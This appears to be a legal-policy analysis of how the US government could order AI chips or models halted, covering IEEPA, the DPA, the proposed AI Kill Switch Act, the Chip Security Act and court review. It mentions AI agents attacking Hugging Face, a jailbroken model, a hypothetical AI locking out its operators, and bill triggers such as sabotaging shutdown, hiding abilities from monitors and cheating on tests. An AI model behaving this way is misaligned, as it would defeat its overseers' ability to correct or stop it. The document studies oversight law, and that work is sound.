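The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, has ordered shutdowns before. In December 2020, security researchers discovered that hackers had put malicious code into updates for Orion, a network-management product made by SolarWinds. CISA told federal agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions immediately. In early 2024 it gave agencies about two days to disconnect vulnerable remote-access equipment made by Ivanti.

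CISA's emergency directives bind only federal civilian agencies because they rest on 44 U.S.C. § 3553, a law about how the government protects its own information. The law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security direct "the head of an agency" to take lawful action to protect the agency's systems, but it excludes military, intelligence and other national security systems. CISA can only urge private companies to take the same precautions.

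A directive can cover systems that a contractor runs on an agency's behalf. If a civilian agency rented part of Site A, CISA could make the agency stop its own jobs there, but the operator could then rent the same chips to another customer.

### The President without a statute

A President with no suitable statute might claim that the Constitution itself lets him stop an attack. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. He cited no particular statute, relying on his general powers as President and Commander in Chief.

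The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3 that June. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the order had to rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution, and he found support in neither. In 1947 Congress had considered letting the government seize plants to settle labor disputes but decided against it. Truman could have tried to requisition property under the DPA, but the government admitted that he had not met that law's conditions.

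Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence than Black's. He judged presidential power by what Congress had done about the matter:

| Position of Congress | The President's power | How a halt order could fall here |
|---|---|---|
| It has authorized the action, expressly or by implication | At its greatest | An IEEPA order against a foreign-owned Site B during a foreign attack |
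| It has neither authorized nor denied the power | Uncertain, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" | An order against Site A, if Congress has left the question open |
| It has opposed the action, expressly or by implication | At its "lowest ebb" | An order against Site A, if the limits in existing laws imply a refusal |

The government would argue that Congress has never prohibited the President from stopping an AI system. The owner of Site A would point out that Congress limited IEEPA to foreign threats, limited the wire power in Section 706 to war or a threat of war, and let the DPA's requisition power expire in 1953. Those limits would mean little if a President could avoid them by citing the Constitution. The owner's argument would be strongest against an order lasting weeks, because Congress would have had time to act.

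For an attack already under way, the government could cite the *Prize Cases* (1863). The Supreme Court upheld President Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, which he had ordered before Congress authorized it, reasoning that a President must resist an attack, including one from inside the country, without waiting for legislation. Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman in the steel seizure case, also thought that the President had extensive authority in a grave emergency if Congress had set no procedure for handling it. On this reasoning, shutting down one building for a few hours while its chips are being used to attack power plants would be easier to defend than running a whole industry.

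Lincoln, however, faced an armed rebellion, while the owner of Site A might be a law-abiding company whose product had failed. Jackson would have given the President wide latitude to use force against foreign enemies, but much less to use it in a lawful dispute at home. He also worried that emergency powers would encourage presidents to find emergencies. The argument for inherent power is therefore plausible for a short measure against an attack that is killing people, but very weak for halting a training run that has not yet harmed anyone.

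The government might do better to ask a court for an injunction. In *In re Debs* (1895), the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against leaders of a railroad strike because the strike obstructed the mail and interstate commerce, although no statute expressly authorized the government's lawsuit. An AI system disabling computers across the country would obstruct commerce too. A judge could issue a temporary order the same day, and an operator who ignored it could be punished for contempt. But judges today might be reluctant to rely on an old decision against strikers, and officials would still have to show that Site A was the source of the attack.

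### Asking companies to stop

The government can make a request without a declared emergency, a foreign interest or a judge's approval. It can also ask for actions that no statute clearly lets it compel, such as ending a training run at Site A or writing firmware that disables chips. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, even though its chief executive objected.

The request to OpenAI was easier to grant than a request to halt chips would be. OpenAI gave up sales for a time, but it could keep running the model for itself and its partners. A company gives up more when it withdraws a service that people already use, and Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable and Mythos until it received Lutnick's letter. A company that expects such a letter may agree to a request sooner, so a request gets part of its force from the legal powers behind it.

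A cloud company that stops a customer's jobs on request takes a legal risk. IEEPA and the DPA protect companies that obey orders, but a company that acts voluntarily may have to rely on its contract terms if the customer sues. It may also worry about losing business to a competitor that refuses the same request.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to "self-police" AI development. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

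The accord's reported terms do not require companies to stop chips when the government asks, or require Nvidia, which signed, to create a halt command. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out AI chips at very large scale, were not among the six companies. The accord could still make a government request more effective if the auditors tested whether each company could shut down its own systems and how long that would take. If a company falsely told the public that it had a working shutdown procedure, the Federal Trade Commission might sue it for deception, but the suit could take years and would not stop the chips during an emergency.

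## Bills that would create a power to order a halt

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors also mention the June order against Anthropic, for which the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

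The bill concerns AI models rather than chips. An order under it could stop chips from running a particular model, but the owner could then use them to run another. A separate bill, the Chip Security Act, would help the government find chips but not turn them off.

### Which systems and companies the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a draft dated July 13, covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The Secretary determines the price, so a developer that owns its chips could not avoid the law by showing it paid less. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, which the 100,000 chips at Site A would use in three weeks.

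To be covered, a company must also operate the system, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Personal, academic and noncommercial uses are exempt.

Read literally, the revenue condition might exclude the newest models. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it generated no revenue in 2025. Anthropic would be covered if regulators counted revenue from its earlier models, but the draft does not specify whether they should. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could settle the question, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

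The law would cover only systems offered to others, not models that a company keeps for its own use. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model at Site A and not be covered until it sold access.

A cloud company that runs another developer's model on its servers and sells access to it would be covered, even if it develops no models itself, because it both operates and offers the system. A company that only rents out chips does neither, and Nvidia would not be covered for selling chips.

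### Keeping a way to stop

DHS would have 90 days to write rules requiring covered companies to maintain four technical abilities:

- stopping inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests
- ending users' access
- suspending particular accounts or patterns of use
- shutting the system down

No existing federal law imposes a general duty on AI companies to work out how to shut down their own models, so an order under IEEPA or the DPA might reach a company that had never done so.

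Companies already sell some of the necessary tools. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company. The product can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials an agent needs to continue.

DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model's answers, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving its users to an earlier version. The sponsors' press release lists slowing a model among the abilities that companies must maintain, but the draft would only require DHS to consider requiring it. DHS would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

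The draft does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown. DHS could perhaps require drills in its rules, but the only verification the text expressly requires comes after DHS has ordered a shutdown.

### What would trigger an order

The Secretary, acting through the director of CISA, must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their agreement. Any of these events would qualify:

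- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down the system, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend, if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

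The draft's examples of loss of control include a system that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure, changes its own safety restrictions, or gets access to its own weights without permission.

None of the triggers requires a foreign threat, a war or a supply problem. An American system running on American chips in Virginia could set off any of them, so the main obstacle to using IEEPA at Site A would not apply.

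Loss of control is very broad because it does not require harm. It might include a coding assistant that cheats on a programmer's tests instead of fixing the program. But the Secretary could not shut down the whole system over something so minor, because the bill requires a response proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy.

In other ways, the triggers are narrow. The incident must already have happened, and outside red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or other structured testing. If a company's tests showed that a model was extremely dangerous, DHS would still have to wait for an incident in ordinary use.

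The bill might therefore not have covered either incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, but the government could argue that the test ended when the agents broke into another company's systems. In the Fable case, the jailbroken model was pursuing its users' goal, not one of its own, and nobody reported harm on the scale the draft requires.

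### From order to court review

An emergency order could require a company to use any of the four abilities that companies must maintain. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users and confirm to DHS that it had complied. Preserving the weights would allow investigators to study the model and the company to restore it if the order proved to be a mistake. The Secretary would have to send Congress a report on the incident and the order.

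| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| As soon as practicable after the order | The company preserves records, notifies users and confirms compliance |
| 48 hours after the order | Last chance to ask the Secretary to reconsider, while the order stays in force |
| Five days after that request | The Secretary decides, and silence counts as a refusal |
| 60 days after the order | Last chance to seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington |

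Companies would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, which is slow for an emergency. A company in OpenAI's position could have traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents and then waited two weeks before telling DHS.

The draft sets no end date for an order and no test for lifting one. By contrast, the Energy Secretary's orders during a grid security emergency expire after 15 days unless the President renews them.

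A company that defied an emergency order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with up to $2 million a day for other violations. The $20 million maximum is about four times what Site A could earn daily by renting out its chips. A company that barely met the revenue condition would earn about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the maximum penalty would be nearly 15 times that revenue. DHS would have to offer a hearing before imposing a fine. If it needed to act quickly, it could ask the Attorney General to go to court, even before a violation had occurred.

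Another clause could weaken the penalties by excusing a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The sponsors probably meant this for small lapses, but a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency could try to invoke it. The draft also lacks the protection from customers' lawsuits that IEEPA and the DPA give to companies that obey orders.

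### If the company cannot stop its model

The bill would not give DHS its own switch or access to companies' servers, as Anadolu Agency explained when the sponsors introduced it. The government would still depend on the company's willingness and ability to obey. The Washington Examiner op-ed *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. Someone would then have to cut the power or disconnect the machines, but if the data center belonged to a company that only rented out chips, DHS could not use this law to make that company do so.

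Lieu told CNBC in August that "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill is better suited to these models because their developers keep control of the weights. Like the June order, it would not affect a copy that Site C had already downloaded.

### Arguments over a purpose-built power

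Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, writes in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He thinks wrongful use or unforeseen problems are far more likely. The draft leaves some room for abuse. After finding that an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order a company to suspend accounts that the Secretary had identified as likely to violate the company's terms of service. The company could appeal on the ground that suspending an account unrelated to the incident was disproportionate, but the suspension would stay in force during the appeal.

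Supporters can answer that the government has already stopped AI models under fewer restraints than the bill would impose. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Rozenshtein thinks the June order exposed an enormous power with no coherent legal framework for using it. The bill would supply some rules, but it would not repeal any existing power, so the Commerce Department could still try another is-informed letter if it found the bill's conditions inconvenient.

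Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and stop there. This concern is more serious because the bill doesn't require drills, so a company could have a procedure on paper that fails in practice. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that no law currently guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their models. Even a weak standard would be an improvement for a company with no working procedure.

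The AI Policy Network also supports the bill. Its president, Mark Beall, compares a shutdown capability to the brakes that let a car go fast. He expects customers to trust companies that can stop their AI agents. If he is right, companies already have a commercial reason to build the capability, though it may be weaker for a company racing to release a model before its rivals.

An attacker who stole the right credentials might also use a shutdown mechanism to disable a service that hospitals or cybersecurity teams depend on. Nvidia's Reber made a similar argument about switches built into chips. But AI companies can already take their services offline, as Anthropic did in June, so some of this risk would exist without the bill. Requiring more than one employee to approve a shutdown would reduce the risk but make the shutdown slower.

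*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a halt, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The bill names an official, but it has CISA, a cybersecurity agency, judge whether a model has hidden its intentions. The government's testers of advanced models work at the Commerce Department, and DHS only has to consult that department.

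The bill is also vague about what "shut down" means. A shutdown presumably includes a company's internal use of a model that it also sells, which the June order did not stop. It is less clear whether the company would have to stop training a successor. The bill does not say how certain the Secretary must be, before ordering a shutdown, that an incident has occurred. That could matter a great deal in the first hours, when nobody may know whether an AI system, a human attacker or an ordinary software fault is responsible.

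### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced it in May 2025. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version 42–0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The rewrite gives the Commerce Department more time and more choice of methods.

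In June, Huizenga proposed adding similar language to the annual defense bill through *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-center chips sent abroad or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to help verify whether anyone has illegally diverted the chips, but it would not have to be part of the chip. Regular inspections could be enough, or statements from a US-based company that keeps control of the chips.

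Commerce could also choose to check location by ping, which times a signal between the chip and a server in a known place. The signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, estimates that this can locate a chip to within about 50 miles and needs only a software update. Light in a fiber-optic cable covers 50 miles and back in about 0.8 milliseconds, so small network delays can make the result less precise. The method could distinguish Malaysia from China but might not distinguish southern Malaysia from Singapore.

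In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced. An owner who knew the date could hide evidence of smuggling before the inspectors arrived.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, claims Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request for comment.

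The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location verification would create new weaknesses in American chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the software would not be a backdoor because the chip's owner would control it. An owner who wanted to hide a chip's location could therefore turn the software off. But the June text would let Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, so turning it off could alert officials.

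### Whether it allows a remote off-switch

The June text states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The clause prevents anyone from reading the Act as an instruction to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid Commerce to require one under another law, so it is narrower than the prohibition the Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes. The amendment also preserves the department's other enforcement powers under ECRA. BIS could therefore try to put a shutdown requirement into an export license, though an exporter might cite the clause as evidence that Congress disapproved.

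The amendment would also make Commerce study stronger measures within two years, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, which would cover offline licensing. Commerce would then have up to two more years to require any enhancements it considered appropriate. Because of the clause on kill switches, Congress would not be telling Commerce to choose licensing, and a chip company would probably sue if Commerce chose it.

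The Act would not help at Site A or Site B, because the June text excludes chips in the United States. At Site C, Commerce could keep a record of where newly exported chips were and who was using them. In an emergency, officials could look up the site's owner immediately instead of asking Nvidia and its distributors. Chips already in the building would not need a verification mechanism unless someone exported or transferred them again.

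### Rival bills and the end of the session

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, and no Senate companion bill is known. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3. If Congress doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, but he will be in a stronger position to promote it, since House Democrats elected him caucus chair in November and their party will control both chambers in the new Congress.

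The Chip Security Act has a better chance of passing soon because its supporters want to attach it to the defense bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Reports differ on their progress. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) stated on November 11 that the Senate version of the defense bill already included the act, but two days later Newsroom America described it as still under consideration. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the final text.

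Lawmakers had not finished work on the chip measures by December 3. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Steinhauser estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the measures would pass. Another, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them, but it would not halt chips already installed.

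The main rival to Lieu's bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and its reported terms do not include a power to order a shutdown. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations in those areas, which could prevent a state from requiring an audit of shutdown procedures, for example. Trahan has since proposed letting states keep stricter laws, but Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by December 1.

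A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would have Congress order a halt itself, by banning artificial superintelligence and temporarily pausing advanced AI development. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which half of American adults favored a pause. A pause written into law would not depend on an official detecting an incident, and it could cover training runs that the AI Kill Switch Act does not. But Congress would have to agree to stop much of an industry before any system had caused a disaster.

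## Court review once the chips are off

A company that receives a halt order will probably obey it first and sue afterwards. The chips will therefore be off when a judge reads the complaint, and the company will be asking to restart something that the government calls dangerous. The judge's options depend partly on which law officials used. For example, a Commerce Department order issued under the DPA is subject to ordinary court review, but Congress ruled out such review for export control orders.

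### Who can sue, and where

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means showing that the order injured it and that a ruling in its favor would probably remedy the injury. The operator can do this easily, since a halt order binds it directly. The vendor can do it if officials tell it to write or send firmware. If the order is directed only at the operator, the vendor has to point to lost sales or support fees.

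A customer's standing to challenge the order depends on what the operator would do without it. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge emissions rules that bound only carmakers, reasoning that fuel sales would probably rise without the rules. A customer could likewise argue that the operator would restore the customer's service if the order were lifted. The argument would fail if the operator had independently decided that the system was too dangerous to run.

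Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes drafting software for lawyers and a customer of Anthropic, sued the government in Washington on June 23, 2026, over that month's order against Anthropic. It claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion's developers include Canadians working in Canada, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported, so it would have lost part of its access even if Anthropic had found a way to serve only Americans. Anthropic did not join the suit, but it had withdrawn the models only because of the order, so Legion could plausibly argue that a win would restore access to Fable 5.

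A foreign company could sue over chips it owns at Site B. Site C's Malaysian owner could argue that officials exceeded their authority under a statute, but it would have few constitutional claims. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

Plaintiffs can usually sue federal officials in Washington, in their home district, or where the events took place. Nvidia could choose northern California, and the owner of Site A could choose Virginia. Some statutes remove this choice by requiring plaintiffs to file directly in an appeals court, as the AI Kill Switch Act would.

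### The first days in court

The fastest remedy is a temporary restraining order. A judge can issue one on the day the company asks, even before the government responds if waiting would cause irreparable harm. An order issued without notice lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for another 14. A preliminary injunction usually takes longer, because both sides submit evidence, but it can last until final judgment. TikTok asked for a preliminary injunction on September 23, 2020, and got it by September 27.

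Anthropic waited longer for relief in 2026, after the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defense work. It sued in California on March 9. Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26 but delayed its effect for seven days (Lin 2026). At that pace, a halt order would keep chips off for at least 24 days after the owner sued, longer than the 18 days in total that the June order kept Fable offline.

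To get either remedy, a company must show that it will probably win, that it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor it. Lost rent may not qualify, because federal courts in Washington generally treat a recoverable financial loss as irreparable only if it threatens the company's existence. Legion's complaint seems written to meet that test, since it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". A start-up whose only asset is a cluster could make the same claim. A cloud company with dozens of sites could not, but it might argue that it would never recover the money from the government.

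Judges use these orders to preserve the status quo, and once the chips are off the two sides will disagree about what the status quo is. Lin restored the position that existed before the Pentagon acted, so an owner could argue that the status quo is a running data center. The government would reply that restarting the chips by mistake could kill people, which is worse than a mistaken delay that mostly costs money. A careful judge might look for a compromise, such as letting the owner use the chips for other work while the suspect model stays off.

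A ruling against the government would lift the legal ban, but the chips would stay off until the operator chose to restart them. If Nvidia had disabled the chips with a firmware update, Nvidia would first have to sign replacement firmware and the operator would have to install it. If the update had permanently damaged the chips, an injunction could not restore them.

### Orders the APA covers

Lawsuits against federal agencies are usually brought under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. The court reviews the record behind an agency's final decision and can set the decision aside if the agency exceeded its statutory authority, skipped a required procedure or failed to give a reasonable explanation.

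A decision does not have to be formal for a court to review it. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated a social media post by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as a final decision. Hegseth had used the post to tell military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic, "effective immediately". But a company that gives in to a mere request may have no decision to challenge.

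| Who signs the halt order | Review under the APA |
|---|---|
| The President, under any law | None |
| Treasury or Commerce, under IEEPA | Ordinary |
| Commerce, under ECRA | None |
| Commerce, under the DPA | Ordinary, with some doubt about the finding of necessity |
| The White House science office, under Section 706 | Disputed |

The President has his own row because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that he is not an "agency". A company can still sue the officials who carry out his order. For example, after President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, Judge Lin found that nine agencies, including the Pentagon, had acted unlawfully by ending their use. She rejected the same claim against five others because they had taken only interim steps.

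Courts routinely review the Treasury's sanctions under the APA, even though IEEPA gives the underlying power to the President. But some judges have treated decisions made under other delegated powers as the President's own, and therefore outside the APA. It is therefore uncertain whether the APA would apply to a Section 706 order signed by the science office.

ECRA's exemption is much broader. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, most of the APA, including its whole chapter on judicial review, does not apply to functions exercised under the export control provisions. This protects is-informed letters, denial orders and the interim controls that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited in June. MLex reported that Legion sued under the APA as well as ECRA and IEEPA. The government would probably have asked the judge to dismiss the APA claim at the outset.

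The DPA, in 50 U.S.C. § 4559, exempts regulations under the Act from the APA's rulemaking and hearing requirements but leaves judicial review in place. The owner of Site A could therefore argue that Commerce had no reasonable basis for its order, or that Commerce broke its own allocation rules by failing to write a supply plan. The government would answer with the Justice Department's view that courts probably cannot review the finding of necessity.

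### Claims outside the APA

When the APA does not apply, a company can bring an ultra vires claim, which alleges that an official acted entirely outside their legal authority. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", meaning that it rarely succeeds. The plaintiff must show that the agency went entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute. Showing that the agency strained the meaning of a vague word is not enough.

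Esquel, a Hong Kong textile company, brought this kind of challenge against BIS after the agency put an Esquel subsidiary on the Entity List over alleged forced labor in Xinjiang. Esquel argued that ECRA did not allow a listing for that reason. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the listing because BIS had not clearly violated the statute.

Legion would have faced the same standard. It could not have won just by showing that Commerce had read the word "export" too broadly. But Legion also argued in its complaint, as Harvard Law Review notes, that Fable and its answers are informational materials. ECRA protects most such materials, so Legion might have been able to point to the specific prohibition that an ultra vires claim needs.

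*Dalton v. Specter* (1994) also limits claims against presidential orders. In that case, over the closure of a naval shipyard in Philadelphia, the Supreme Court held that a President who exceeds his authority under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. It added that courts cannot review how he uses discretion that a statute gives him. Judge Lin relied on *Dalton* to reject Anthropic's claim that President Trump had no authority to issue his directive to the agencies.

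*Dalton* might not protect a halt order at Site A. An owner could argue that no foreigner has any interest in its chips, so IEEPA gives the President no discretion over them. The importers who defeated the IEEPA tariffs also argued that the President lacked the power, rather than that he had used it badly.

Constitutional claims survive even ECRA's exemption, because courts will not assume that Congress meant to bar them unless it says so clearly.

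### Notice and a chance to reply

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking away liberty or property without due process, which normally includes notice and an opportunity to respond. The leading national security case began in 2012, when Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon. CFIUS, which reviews foreign takeovers, told Ralls to stop building and leave the sites, and President Obama then ordered it to sell the projects.

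The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure. The company had a right to be told about the proposed action, see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, though the ruling did not restore its ownership of the wind farms.

The same court reached a similar result in August 2026, in an opinion by Judge Garcia (2026) about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. The Pentagon had listed Hesai as a Chinese military company without the necessary process. The court sent the matter back to the Pentagon but left the listing in force. A chip owner could likewise prove that officials should have consulted it and still have to keep its chips off. The cases are also slow. The drone maker DJI sued over a similar listing in October 2024, and the D.C. Circuit (2026) did not rule on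 its appeal until August 2026.

In an emergency, the government may act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets federal inspectors immediately stop mining that endangers the public. A halt at Site A would be comparable, because Site A, like a mine, is a lawful business that can become dangerous. But the mining law gives mine owners a quick way to seek relief, and most of the laws that could be used to order a halt do not.

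The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that urgency can justify holding a hearing after the government acts, such as when an owner might otherwise move assets before they are frozen. It found no such urgency in Anthropic's case. The Pentagon feared that a future version of Claude might contain hidden flaws, but it tests each version and decides when to install it, so it had time to hear from the company first. The government would have a stronger argument for urgency on the first night of an AI emergency, but that argument would weaken each week the chips stayed off without a hearing.

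Notice can also prevent mistakes. The Pentagon justified the designation in a four-page memo by warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government did not dispute Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after the military installs it. Officials could make the same mistake by sending a halt order to a developer that no longer controls the model, and a phone call beforehand might reveal the error.

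An owner might also have a Fourth Amendment claim. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit held that the Treasury needed a warrant to freeze an Oregon charity's assets under IEEPA. Courts outside that circuit need not follow the ruling, and an emergency might excuse the government from getting a warrant at first.

### Firmware and models as speech

Nvidia could argue that an order to write disabling firmware forces it to speak. Courts have treated source code as speech since at least 2000, when an appeals court ruled for a law professor who wanted to publish encryption programs. Apple made a similar argument against the FBI in 2016. Nvidia's argument would have some force because the company has publicly said its chips should have no kill switch, and by digitally signing the firmware it would be vouching for the code.

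But courts distinguish what code expresses from what it does. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting software that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the software's function. Firmware that disables a chip would instruct the chip rather than inform a reader, so a judge would probably give it limited protection as speech. Nvidia's claim would be even weaker if officials asked it to send a file it had already written.

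An operator could raise a different First Amendment claim if a halt shut down a chatbot. The government's answer would be helped by *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed the First Amendment applied but found that the law targeted Chinese access to Americans' data, not the content of videos. It therefore asked only whether the law served an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, and it gave weight to the government's predictions about the danger.

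A halt order meant to stop a cyberattack could meet the same test. It would be more vulnerable to challenge if officials shut down an entire site when they could have stopped one model, or if they acted because they objected to the model's opinions. An emergency order might also rest on a few hours of work, whereas the act of Congress that TikTok unsuccessfully challenged followed years of investigation and negotiation.

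If officials asked a court to make Nvidia help instead of relying on an emergency statute, they would probably use the All Writs Act. The main precedent is *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), in which the Supreme Court made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialed. The Court noted that the company was closely connected to the matter, that its help was necessary and that the burden was small because the company already used such devices in its own business. Nvidia's connection might be weaker, since it may have sold the chips years earlier, and its burden might be greater, since it would have to build a tool it does not have. The Act also applies only in support of a case that a court already has power to hear, so officials would first have to apply for a warrant or file a lawsuit.

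### Secret evidence and national security

If the government's evidence of the danger is classified, IEEPA lets officials show it to the judge without showing it to the owner (50 U.S.C. § 1702(c)). Under *Ralls*, officials ordinarily still have to disclose the unclassified part of their case. Section 1702(c) does not create any right to judicial review.

Relying heavily on secret evidence is risky. In the TikTok case, the government filed classified material that the company could not see, and the Supreme Court based its decision entirely on the public record. A halt order would be easier to defend in court if officials could cite network logs or test results that the owner's engineers can check.

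The government might also ask a judge to dismiss the case because it raises a political question, one the Constitution leaves to the President or Congress. In 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant that officials had linked to Osama bin Laden. The plant's owners sued, but in *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States* (2010) the D.C. Circuit refused to decide whether the attack was justified. It said courts can decide the separate question of whether officials had legal authority to act.

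That distinction would probably let a lawsuit over Site A or Site B proceed, because the owner would be asking the court what IEEPA or the DPA allows. The D.C. Circuit rejected a political question argument in *Ralls* for similar reasons. If the American military disabled Site C with a missile or a cyberattack, a court would probably dismiss the owner's case under *El-Shifa*.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

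No court has yet ruled on an order to halt AI chips, but two have ruled on the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. After the dispute over military uses of Claude, the Pentagon made its supply-chain designation under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designation under each statute in a different court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives the timeline of the Washington case.

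| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Emergency relief | Granted March 26, 17 days after the suit | Refused April 8, 28 days after the request |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, September 25 |

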